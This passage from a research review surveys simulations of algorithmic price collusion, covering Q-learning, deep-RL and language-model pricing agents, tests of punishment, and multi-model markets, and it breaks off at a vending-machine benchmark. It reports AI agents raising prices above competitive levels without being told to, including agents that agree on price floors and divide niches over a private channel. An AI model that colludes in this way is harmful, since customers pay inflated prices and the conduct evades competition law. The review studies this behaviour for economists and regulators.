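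The monopoly price in this market is 0.5, at which each seller earns 0.125 a round. Klein's competitive benchmark is a price cycle rather than a constant price equal to cost, because patient sellers who take turns would not stay at cost even if they were fully rational. In the cycle, the sellers undercut each other one step at a time until the price reaches the bottom, and then one of them jumps back to a higher price. Each earns about 0.061 a round on average.

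Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 rounds each. In 667 of them, the two sellers settled on a fixed price that earned them more than the benchmark, and neither could have gained by switching to another policy. In 241 of those 667, they settled on the monopoly price.

When Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven, almost no run ended with both sellers responding optimally to each other. Prices repeatedly drifted down in small steps and then jumped up, and the same seller made every jump in a given run. That seller gave up sales by raising its price first, while its rival earned about as much as it would under a shared monopoly, or more. Average prices and profits were still above the competitive benchmark. But the market would look to customers like a price war most of the time, and an investigator who expected collusion to produce stable prices could miss it.

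In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero added random costs to Klein's market. Profits remained above the competitive level, but price wars replaced fixed prices and regular cycles as uncertainty grew.

### Would a firm wait that long?

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue that these results give competition authorities little reason to worry yet. One of their objections is that Q-learning reaches collusive outcomes too slowly to matter for what the firm is trying to maximize.

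The experimenters gave the sellers the goal of maximizing discounted profit, with a discount factor of δ = 0.95 per round. If profit were the same in every round, the first 100 rounds would make up 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent, of the total. The sellers price almost entirely at random during those rounds, and high prices that arrive after several hundred thousand rounds add almost nothing to discounted profit. The profit gain does not reflect this because it counts only the rounds after learning has finished.

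A discount factor δ of 0.95 is unrealistic for a firm that reprices every hour. Such a firm would discount the next round's profit by only a tiny fraction of a percent, so it would care about profits much further in the future. The simulations use 0.95 partly because Q-learning works worse when δ is very close to 1, as both Calvano and colleagues and Klein found.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also object that the two firms are committed to the same algorithm, settings and list of prices from the same starting moment. The firms stay committed even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. Den Boer and colleagues argue that so much synchronization suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange it. In the 2022 working-paper version, they also simplified the market to two prices, and even then the sellers did not reliably learn collusive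 strategies.

The point about identical settings is weaker than the one about time, because Klein reports similar results when the two sellers have different learning rates, although both still use Q-learning. The choice of algorithm matters more, since a firm that can earn more with different software has no reason to keep using Q-learning.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that learning is too slow. They pointed out that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its software in a simulator before using it. Such training has limits, because sellers that have learned to keep prices high with one seller mostly fail to do so with a new one. Calvano and colleagues also suggested that more advanced algorithms would learn faster, but left that to later work.

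### Fifty thousand rounds

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested that suggestion in the same logit market with the soft actor-critic algorithm. Each seller has two neural networks. The critic estimates the profit that will follow from any price, given the last prices, and the actor uses those estimates to choose a range of prices from which it draws at random. Adjusting a network changes its estimates for many prices at once, whereas a Q-learner that tries 1.70 learns nothing about 1.71. The networks also learn where to explore, so a seller can experiment less in situations it already handles well. Each seller aims to maximize average profit per round, which avoids having to choose a discount factor.

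Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 rounds. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed. The final profit gain averaged about 30 percent, with a range of 10 to 60 percent. If both sellers charge the same price, a gain of 30 percent corresponds to a price of about 1.56, which is 6 percent above the competitive price. Calvano's sellers learned much more slowly but ended up about 20 percent above the competitive price. The average gain in Frick's simulations was also below the 40 percent that two sellers would get by picking prices at random from the permitted range.

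Frick then forced each seller in turn to cut its price for one round. In 36 percent of the tests, the cut did not increase the seller's profit. In the rest, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent or less. But 41 percent of cuts also failed to increase profit after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. Near the competitive price, a seller has almost nothing to gain from a cut whether or not its rival retaliates. The 36 percent figure is better evidence of collusion at round 50,000, when prices were higher, but it does not measure the share of markets in which sellers had learned to collude.

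The profit gain fell to about 25 percent with three sellers. With four, a sizable share of price cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 rounds.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts its policy in small steps using only recent experience. Sellers using PPO reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds because they charged high prices whatever their rival did. A competitor could exploit such a seller by undercutting it. A firm that noticed this would probably replace the software, but until then customers would pay nearly monopoly prices.

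How long any of this would take depends on how often the sellers reprice:

| Simulation | Rounds | Repricing every hour | Repricing every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, middle of the tested settings | 850,000 | 97 years | 1.6 years |
| Frick, soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 35 days |
| Frick, PPO | 5,000 | 7 months | 3.5 days |

The last column is optimistic for most products. Frick notes that a round has to last long enough for customers to react to the new price and for the seller to see the profit. The simulated sellers see the exact profit from every price they try. A shop that sells ten pairs of headphones a day would make no sales in almost every minute, and would need many repetitions to tell a good price from a bad one. Minute-by-minute learning is more plausible for a large marketplace with thousands of sales an hour. With hourly repricing, soft actor-critic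 shortens the learning time from longer than most firms survive to roughly the period a long-term business plan covers. This weakens the objection that learning takes too long, but doesn't remove it.

### Letting firms choose their software

Frick's sellers are still committed to one algorithm. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, address that objection by treating the choice of software as a game of its own, which they call a meta-game. Each firm picks a trained policy and decides how quickly that policy should keep learning once in use. They ask whether firms that choose in their own interest would still end up with high prices.

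Luo and colleagues first trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers with varied settings, which gave them 1,000 policies. They sorted the policies by how well each did with its training partner and against an opponent designed to exploit it. "Colluding" policies did well only with their training partners, and "robust colluding" policies did well in both cases. A third group colluded little even with their training partners. Each firm could combine a policy from any group with a fast, medium or slow learning rate, or start from random values. Sellers from different training pairs then played each other for 10,000 rounds, about three months if they reprice every 15 minutes.

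When the firms had equal costs, one stable outcome was for both to choose a colluding policy that learns fast. Neither could do better by switching to another available policy, and together they reached a profit gain of about 70 percent. In another stable outcome, the firms chose at random among several colluding policies and reached about 50 percent. Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with a finer set of learning rates and found that high prices did not require both firms to choose the same rate.

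The result reversed when one firm's costs were 1 and the other's 0.8. The low-cost firm did best with policies that collude little, because it could take customers from its rival, and the high prices did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found a 76 percent profit gain with an even larger difference in costs, but their sellers could not choose a different strategy. Few real competitors have identical costs, so this result is the stronger reason to doubt that the earlier simulations generalize. Luo and colleagues also found less collusion when the sellers interacted for less time or started with low estimates of what cooperation would earn.

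The three months do not include training, which Luo and colleagues treat as free and unlimited. They also trained the policies in a market with exactly the costs and demand that the sellers would later face. A firm could do this only if it had a very accurate model of its customers and its rival. In these comparisons, firms could choose only among Q-learning policies.

### Algorithms and markets that change the result

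Other studies replace the Q-learner's table with a neural network, and their results conflict. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares ordinary Q-learning with PPO and with deep Q-networks (DQN), which use a neural network to estimate Q-learning's values. The comparison covers three markets: identical products, identical products with limited production capacity, and the logit market. Q-learning tended to produce the highest prices, while PPO and DQN generally produced prices closer to the competitive level.

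High prices were also less likely when a PPO seller faced a DQN seller than when both used the same algorithm. When Deng and colleagues matched a trained Q-learner against one of the newer algorithms, the newer one soon earned more. This supports den Boer and colleagues' argument, since a firm that can choose its algorithm would have a reason to drop Q-learning, and prices might fall once it did.

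PPO sellers charged nearly competitive prices in simulations by Deng and colleagues but earned nearly monopoly profits in Frick's. Both studies used logit markets, so the difference probably comes at least partly from how they set up the algorithm's exploration, learning speed and observations. A rule that approved PPO and banned Q-learning would therefore protect customers poorly.

Sellers of airline tickets or hotel rooms also have a fixed stock and a date after which anything unsold is worthless. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) simulated two such sellers, who saw each other's last price and remaining stock. Sellers trained with the PPO and DQN algorithms both learned to keep prices high, even though in theory a known last round rules out retaliation and should therefore restore competition. They faced the same rival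 every selling season and carried over what they had learned from one season to the next. Changing the algorithms' settings made little difference, except when the researchers deliberately made the learning unstable, which led the sellers to compete.

Collusion may also depend on what sellers know about demand. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations could not see swings in demand before setting their prices. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, studied how Q-learning sellers price when they can. In theory, such information may make high prices harder to sustain. Klein describes two models, by Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019) and O'Connor and Wilson (2020), in which better demand forecasts raise the profit from undercutting as well as from colluding.

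### From the model to the market

Simulations can test causes in a way that real price records rarely allow, because an experimenter can change one setting, keep the others fixed and rerun the market a thousand times. When Calvano and colleagues made the sellers less patient by lowering the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from more than 80 percent to 16 percent. Much of the remaining gain could come from the list of permitted prices, since the competitive price falls between two of them and rounding it up would alone produce a gain of about 12 percent. The sellers had no channel for communicating and no instruction to cooperate, so neither can explain the high prices they reached when they were patient.

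The profit gain rose slightly as the discount factor fell below 0.35, although less patient sellers should find it harder to collude. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because the discount factor also affects how strongly new profits change the old estimates. A reader could therefore mistake an effect of learning speed for an effect of patience.

Simulations are much weaker evidence of how often any of this happens in business. Firms rarely disclose their pricing software, and Klein doubts that any use pure Q-learning. Most of the simulated markets leave out new competitors, managers who override strange prices, and lasting changes in one firm's costs that its rivals cannot see. Calvano and colleagues single out such hidden changes as a possible obstacle to collusion, because a seller could not tell whether its rival had cut its price to win customers or because its costs had fallen.

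The percentages also depend on which cases the researchers chose to run. In Klein's simulations, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with stable high prices when two Q-learners chose among seven prices, but almost none did when there were 25 prices. Estimating how many real markets behave this way would require knowing which algorithms firms use, how they configure them, and how often rivals with similar costs meet. None of the simulations measures those things.

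## Do the agents really punish price cuts? Tests on trained sellers

Customers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but the cause matters for lowering it. If each seller avoids undercutting because its rival would retaliate, the pair resembles a cartel, formed without any meeting. If the sellers never learned that a lower price would earn more, the high price results from incomplete learning, and better software might remove it. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, argue that high prices alone don't show collusion. Sellers collude, in the economic sense, only if their responses to past price cuts make such cuts unprofitable. Researchers have therefore tested how trained sellers respond to price cuts.

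### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues devised the standard test, known as an impulse response. They waited until two Q-learning sellers had settled on their pricing policies, then forced one to cut its price for one round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the seller that had cut its price went back to following its own in the next round.

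When both sellers had settled on 1.78 and one cut its price, the rival lowered its own by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.55. Both prices were usually back at 1.78 within about six rounds. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3 to 4 percent. Across all sessions, such cuts were unprofitable more than nine times out of ten. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned a reward-punishment scheme.

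The researchers also considered whether prices might simply return to their earlier level after any disturbance. When they forced a small cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers dropped to about 1.55 in the next round before raising their prices again. A simple return would have raised prices immediately, so the further drop is consistent with punishment.

These sellers look up their prices in a table, where neighbouring entries can be very different. After a forced price cut, the rival's average price was about 1.55, whether the cut was large or small. It was between about 1.53 and 1.60 for pairs that had settled anywhere from 1.70 to 1.97. A fixed punishment would produce this pattern, but so would a table with fairly low prices in nearly every entry away from the settled one. Early training could leave such entries behind. Both sellers price almost entirely at random at the start, and Den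 Boer and colleagues calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that the best price against a rival who prices at random is 1.58.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious if the sellers are merely missing chances to earn more. They compared the random exploration of their 2020 experiment with optimistic initialization, the exploration method Asker and colleagues used, which starts every estimate too high. The market had identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who pay up to 2.

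Sellers without memory that explored at random almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. With optimistic initialization, they settled on much higher prices. The same difference appeared among sellers that remembered the last prices but put almost no weight on future profit. When sellers with memory explored at random, prices rose only as the sellers put more weight on future profit, and the most patient pairs earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. In those patient pairs, when one seller was forced to cut its price, the other punished it. This didn't happen in the optimistic pairs that lacked memory or patience.

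The effect of removing memory or patience is the best evidence for retaliation, because it does not depend on interpreting the price path after a forced cut. If estimation errors alone kept prices high, removing either one should have made much less difference. The result shows that past prices and future profit both matter, but not that the sellers' reactions would deter every profitable price cut.

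### Price rises start price wars too

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises, like price cuts, set off aggressive price wars. A cartel member would have little reason to punish a rival's price rise, because the rise brings it customers. Some of the sellers even settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished moves away from those outcomes.

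Calvano and colleagues (2023) replied that collusion is still genuine when sellers punish price rises as well as cuts, because sellers following the simplest punishment rule in theory also respond to any departure from the agreed price. Epivent and Lambin accept that this behaviour is possible in equilibrium, and Calvano and colleagues concede that it is puzzling for sellers to learn it by trial and error.

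In November 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published a larger set of tests. After training their 1,024 pairs for two million rounds each, they switched off learning and exploration, so every reaction came from the finished tables. When they forced one seller to cut its price, they found the original pattern again. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006, or 98 percent, both prices returned to their earlier level or cycle, after 4.7 rounds on average.

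They then forced one seller up to the monopoly price. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price, to about 1.51, and prices recovered as before. The rival's cut of about 0.27 was nearly as large as the average drop of 0.30 after a price cut. A rule that punishes every departure could produce this, but the sellers were clearly not reacting to undercutting in particular.

### Why prices return from anywhere

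With learning switched off, the last two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so any sequence must eventually repeat a pair and then cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed all 225 starting points for every pair of sellers. In 914 of the 1,024 seller pairs, or 89 percent, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle. Prices in these seller pairs return there after any disturbance, so we can't tell from the return what the sellers are responding to.

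The disagreement is mainly about what the pattern means. Calvano and colleagues had already reported nearly the same figure, 92 percent, but interpreted it as sellers reliably restarting cooperation. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) also maps where each pair of prices leads. It treats a single high-priced end point, which sellers reach through very low prices, as a sign of reward and punishment.

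Some of the pattern appears without any training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and repeated the forced cuts. Prices returned exactly to their earlier level in 70 percent of trials, taking about 14 rounds. With trained sellers, prices did so in 99 percent of trials, taking about 5 rounds, and the level they returned to was usually higher than with the random tables.

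However, sellers can really be punishing price cuts even if their prices always end up at the same point. Den Boer and colleagues describe a rule called win-stay, lose-shift for a market with just two prices. Each seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last time, and the low price if they differed. After one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for a round and then return to the high one. Prices return to the high level from every starting point, but the low-price round still deters patient sellers from cutting.

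In 1,000 simulations of that market, den Boer and colleagues found that about 41 percent of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, while about 53 percent ended with policies that were not an equilibrium. Some Q-learners do learn a genuine punishment rule, at least in a very simple market, but they are far from reliable in doing so.

### Trained sellers meet a stranger

A seller that had learned a general rule for rewarding cooperation should be able to use it with other opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each of their 2,048 trained sellers with a scripted rival that charged a high price until the seller undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the sellers had undercut the rival.

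The table size does not explain this, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size, and both worked as designed. One rule charged the competitive price for as long as the rival undercut it, then went back to the higher price, while the other never raised its price again after being undercut.

Their comparison of learned reactions with the most profitable one-round response to each rival price is less informative. The rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.18, but a seller that punished price cuts in the textbook way, charging 1.78 when its rival had done so and the competitive price otherwise, would score about 0.12.

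In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn switched learning off and re-paired sellers that had trained separately. The sellers had 20 prices to choose from and had reached high profits with their training partners. With new partners, they fell to competitive play on average and did not recover. Two pairs that had settled on the same high price also reacted differently to forced price cuts. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each policy had adapted so closely to one rival that it failed with another.

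Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matchings. The collusion index fell 80 percent, from 0.669 to 0.134. In the table, the rows for scripted rivals count only the trained seller's price.

| Opponent | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Its training partner | 0.67 |
| A rival that always charges the monopoly price | 0.22 |
| Nine scripted rivals, on average | 0.16 |
| A trained seller from another pair | 0.13 |
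| A trained seller from another pair that had settled on the same price | 0.14 |
| A rival that always charges the competitive price | 0.12 |

The sellers barely adjusted their prices to their rival's, charging about 1.57 on average against a rival that always charged the monopoly price and 1.53 against one that always charged the competitive price. The most profitable responses would have been about 1.66 and 1.47, respectively.

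When Calvano and colleagues paired their sellers with new partners in 2020, they let them keep learning, and the profit gain at first dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. A price index of 0.134 corresponds to a profit gain of about 22 percent if both sellers charge the same price, so the drop was about the same size in both studies.

They disagree more about what the result means. Two sellers that really do punish price cuts, but had settled on different prices with their usual partners, would also start punishing each other as soon as they met. Pairing sellers that had settled on the same price partly answers this objection, since those pairs did no better. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 starting points, and two sellers that had both settled on a constant price of 1.78 should stay there if they start there. The test shows that sellers cannot return to a high price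 with an unfamiliar partner, but it is weaker evidence about whether they punish their usual one.

Sellers with less information can be more robust to re-pairing. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each seller see only its own last price, pairs in the higher-cost versions of the market still reached high profits and kept them after re-pairing. Such a seller cannot directly punish a rival whose price it never sees. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) describes a different mechanism, called self-punishment. A seller's own price cut can lead its policy to choose further low prices, making the cut unprofitable even if the rival never reacts.

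### Which price cuts pay?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the standard one-round cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, the seller gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 afterwards.

But a seller could do more than cut its price once and return to its old policy. With the partner's table fixed, the seller's best possible plan can be found exactly by solving an optimization problem with 225 situations. The best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Both sellers were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

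That gain is larger than simple undercutting would usually bring. At a price of 1.776, a seller would earn only about 10 percent more by undercutting a rival that never reacted. To earn 17.5 percent more, it would have to exploit oddities in its partner's table to push the partner's price above 1.776 at least some of the time.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the scheme "deters only the deviation no optimizer would choose". This is a fair objection to calling the pair's play an equilibrium, but it is less convincing as a description of a market. To find the best plan, a firm would need a copy of its rival's software or long, expensive experiments. A manager who tries a lower price for a day would be making the kind of cut that usually loses money.

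The 17.5 percent gain also seems to contradict the estimate by Calvano and colleagues that their sellers lost just 0.2 percent by not responding optimally at their usual prices. They classified about half of their sessions as equilibria. In their appendix, they define the loss as the distance from a best response to the rival's strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the calculation instead measured the gain from changing one price and then returning to the old policy.

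If they are right, the figures can be reconciled. Calvano and colleagues' loss averages 1.8 percent across all 225 situations, and with a discount factor of 0.95, gains of that size in every round could add up to about 36 percent. But a seller could then still profit from a longer plan in some of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues counted as equilibria, so those sessions would not be equilibria.

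Another experiment by Calvano and colleagues suggests that prices can sometimes stay high without the threat of punishment. When one seller entered and left the market at random, rivals responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own prices by less than 1 percent on average. More than half of the forced cuts were profitable, yet the profit gain remained above 56 percent. Learning was harder in this market, which may be why sellers did not make these profitable cuts on their own.

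### Prices the sellers hardly ever tried

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute these results to fading exploration. As the sellers experiment less, they keep returning to a few pairs of prices. The table entries for other pairs still contain their starting values or reflect only a handful of trials. Each seller's estimates may then be accurate for the prices it regularly encounters but wrong for others, because it no longer gathers evidence about them. The researchers compare this to what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which nobody's experience contradicts their mistaken beliefs.

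If that is right, spreading the same training over more possible prices should weaken coordination. They tested this with 1,024 pairs at each grid size:

| Prices available | Table entries per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 |

The index fell as predicted, but on the finest grids this may be because the sellers had barely learned. In two million rounds, a seller updates each entry only twice on average with 100 prices, and less than once with 200. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is the best price against a random rival and the one a seller would choose from the starting values in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Nearly every pair on the two finest grids ended at the same level, which fits this explanation. Calvano and colleagues let their sellers train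 until they settled and still found a 70 percent profit gain with 100 prices. A longer list of prices therefore might not protect customers if the software had enough time to learn.

The training schedule affects the main results too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million rounds and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When they retrained five pairs without restarts and under Calvano and colleagues' original stopping rule, all five reproduced the drop and return, and the one-round cut was always unprofitable. Four of the five sellers they tested undercut the cooperative rival. Better training reduced the gain from the best plan from 17.5 percent to 10.4 percent, but five pairs are too few to show how much further it could reduce it.

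All of these pairs used Q-learning tables in one market with one discount factor. Sellers that use neural networks may respond more consistently to unfamiliar prices. Frick found punishment followed by recovery in every run kept for that part of the analysis, with less variation than among Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners. Those runs appear to exclude any in which the forced cut was profitable, so they do not show how often such sellers learn to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that their argument about repeating sequences does not apply to neural networks, although their other tests could.

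### Breaking up a pair

Customers are harmed whichever side of this dispute is right, because prices settled well above the competitive level in both the original experiment and the new one. The evidence for retaliation supports the narrower claim that patient sellers with memory often learn responses that make a brief price cut unprofitable. It is still disputed whether those responses keep prices high, since sellers may also never try more profitable plans.

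If high prices depend on two particular policies that trained together, replacing or retraining one seller should lower them, though perhaps only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired trained sellers and let them keep learning, the sellers recovered most of their extra profit in less than a tenth of the original training time, though this still took tens of thousands of rounds. Thirty thousand rounds would take more than three years if the sellers repriced every hour, but about three weeks if they repriced every minute.

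## Experiments with language-model agents as sellers

Sellers that run on large language models don't need the long training in the market that Q-learners do. A large language model is a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and then to follow instructions. The text includes business textbooks, accounts of price wars and reports of cartel trials, so the model can apply ideas that a Q-learner would have to find by trial and error.

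A language-model agent is a language model given a goal, tools and a memory, and left to act over many steps. As a seller, it receives a message each round with recent prices and its own results, and replies with a new price and usually a written plan. The model does not change while the market runs, so the agent adapts only through the notes and price records in its next message. An experiment can therefore finish in a few hundred rounds. Researchers can also read what the agent wrote when it set each price.

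### What the prompt asks for

Each of these agents works from a written prompt, although researchers describe them as colluding without instruction. *Who Leads and Who Collects* uses a shortened version of the prompt from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). In the shortened version, the agent is "the pricing manager of Firm A" and its goal is to "maximize the firm's cumulative profit over the long run". The prompt also specifies that four firms each sell one differentiated product, a unit costs 1.00, prices must be between 0.00 and 5.00, all firms set prices simultaneously, and the game "lasts an unknown number of rounds".

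The agent must reply with a price, a plan of at most 40 words and an "insight" of at most 40 words about what it has learned. Those notes and a table of the last 20 rounds are its only memory. The prompt does not mention undercutting, coordination, rivals' strategies or the law.

The owner in this set-up asked for profit, not high prices, so any resulting collusion is unintended in the sense used here. But two parts of the prompt favor collusion. The phrase "over the long run" gives weight to future profits, as a high discount factor does for a Q-learner, and the unknown ending removes the last round, from which cooperation would in theory unravel. Both also accurately describe an ordinary shop's situation, so a real owner could easily write the same thing.

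A human manager given this instruction would normally take it to mean profit within the law. The prompt doesn't state that limit, so the model has to supply it. An owner who added "avoid price wars" would come much closer to asking for the result.

### Two sellers running on GPT-4

Fish and colleagues put their agents in the same logit market that Calvano and colleagues used, with the same costs and customers. They multiplied the currency by 1, 3.2 or 10, chosen at random, in case the size of the numbers affected a language model. The competitive price was 1.47, 4.71 or 14.73, and the monopoly price was 1.93, 6.16 or 19.25. After each of 300 rounds, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It never saw the demand formula, and its instructions did not identify its rival as a computer.

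Fish and colleagues first tested each model as the only seller in a market, because an agent that cannot find the best price for a monopolist might mistakenly charge too much when it has a rival. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2022, failed this test, while GPT-4, from 2023, reliably found the right price, so they used it for the market with two sellers.

Those sellers quickly and consistently settled on prices above the competitive level. With hourly repricing, 300 rounds take less than two weeks, compared with about 97 years for the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues. This largely answers the objection that learning takes too long to matter. The result also held when demand was noisy or uneven and when the two firms used different pricing algorithms, which weakens the objection that firms would first have to agree on which software to use.

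Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both told the agent to pursue long-term profit and differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. The first prompt ended that paragraph by repeating the goal, and the second by mentioning that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's.

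GPT-4's training text would already have included everything in the reminder about quantity, so the reminder probably worked by drawing attention to price cuts. But the same information was new to the much simpler agents of Asker and colleagues.

Sellers can earn near-monopoly profit at a range of prices. When two sellers both charge between about 1.85 and 2.00, they collect at least 96 percent of the possible extra profit, but customers are noticeably worse off at the top of that range.

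In the pricing experiments, the prompt's wording changed only how far prices rose, but in auctions it determined whether the agents colluded at all. Fish and colleagues tested agents in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so low bids leave the seller with less money. When the prompt pointed out that lower winning bids mean higher profits, the agents bid below the competitive level and earned extra profit. When it stressed that higher bids win more auctions, they bid roughly as competitors would.

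### The agents' written plans

Unlike a Q-learner's table, a language-model agent's notes include reasons, but these need not match the process that produced the agent's answer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites evidence of this from Turpin and colleagues (2023) and treats its own agents' notes only as descriptions.

Besides reading the agents' notes, Fish and colleagues tested whether this written reasoning affected the agents' behaviour. They used a technique that estimates how an agent would behave if its written reasoning were different. The results suggested that the agents avoid strategies that set off a price war. Agents given the prompt that produced higher prices were also more concerned about price wars.

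The researchers then looked at how each seller's prices followed its rival's. An agent tended to charge low prices for several rounds after its rival charged a low price, and high prices after a high one, with the effect fading over time. A reward-punishment scheme would produce this pattern. It also makes more sense than the behaviour of the Q-learners that answered price rises with price wars. But the researchers observed normal play and did not force price cuts, so some of the pattern could reflect both agents reacting to the same recent history.

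Fish and colleagues also sorted the agents' reasoning by theme. Agents given the prompt that led to higher prices wrote more about sustaining price levels and reacting to the competitor, while the others wrote more about undercutting and exploring. They compare this with a survey by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while managers with lower skills preferred cutting them and overestimated what the cuts would earn. The similarity suggests that an agent can reach high prices by following advice that many competent business people would give, though it doesn't prove that the models reason as managers do.

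### Four sellers from four model families

If competing shops buy their software from different vendors, their agents may run on different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) tests this case in a four-seller version of the same market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. High prices are harder to sustain with four sellers than with two. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's profit drops to 0.08. If retaliation lasts forever, the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.56 with four.

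The sellers ran on Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models, in each case the provider's cheapest, with reasoning set as low as possible. There were 11 combinations: four markets with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The profit gain in the single-model markets varied enormously:

| All four sellers run on | Average profit gain |
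|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None, because prices drifted above the monopoly level |

In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, four Q-learners reached 56 percent. The GPT sellers' prices never settled, which looks more like incompetence than collusion. GPT-4 behaved differently in the two-seller market, so these results describe particular models, not every model a company sells.

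Mixing models did not lower profits by itself. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and markets that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest price and settled at the highest. Claude opened lower and lowered its price as its rivals lowered theirs. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in any market.

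Of the three models that did settle, DeepSeek earned the most, Claude came second, and Gemini, which pulled prices up, earned the least. The other sellers priced a few cents below Gemini, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Being undercut is costly in the logit market, where a seller that charges 1.95 beside a rival at 2.00 sells 22 percent more units than the rival and earns about 16 percent more profit.

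Economists have long called this price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price for others to follow and loses sales to them. This pattern also gives the firm using Gemini a reason to switch to DeepSeek. If every firm switched, the result would be the all-DeepSeek market, which achieved a gain of only 24 percent. Firms that choose software for their own benefit might therefore undo some of the collusion, although the experiment did not let them choose.

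### A private channel between sellers

The agents in both studies could communicate only through their prices. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which agents could also talk. Three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs competed in a pricing game, each maximizing its own profit. Some groups had a private back-channel.

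Those groups started colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one agent wrote to its rivals that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. By round 3, the agents had agreed on price floors. This collusion was explicit rather than tacit, since the agents communicated and reached an agreement, but nobody had told them to use the channel to collude.

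Agents with no direct channel to one another matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because competitors selling an identical product would also match prices near cost. Collusion differs from competition in how far the matched price stays above the wholesale price of 10.

Anthropic attributes the collusion to its agents' similar behavior. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, which can remove the differences that drive competition. But similar agents do not always cooperate. The same similarity led agents to flood a shared job queue, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it led them all to betray one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward. The mixed markets in *Who Leads and Who Collects* also suggest that sellers can keep prices high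 without being similar.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market, as the offer to split niches suggests. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms run by language models each chose how much of two commodities to sell. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the commodity that the other could make more cheaply. Buyers of each commodity then had only one seller, even though neither firm had matched the other's price.

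### Cartels among vending machines

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at one location and can email each other.

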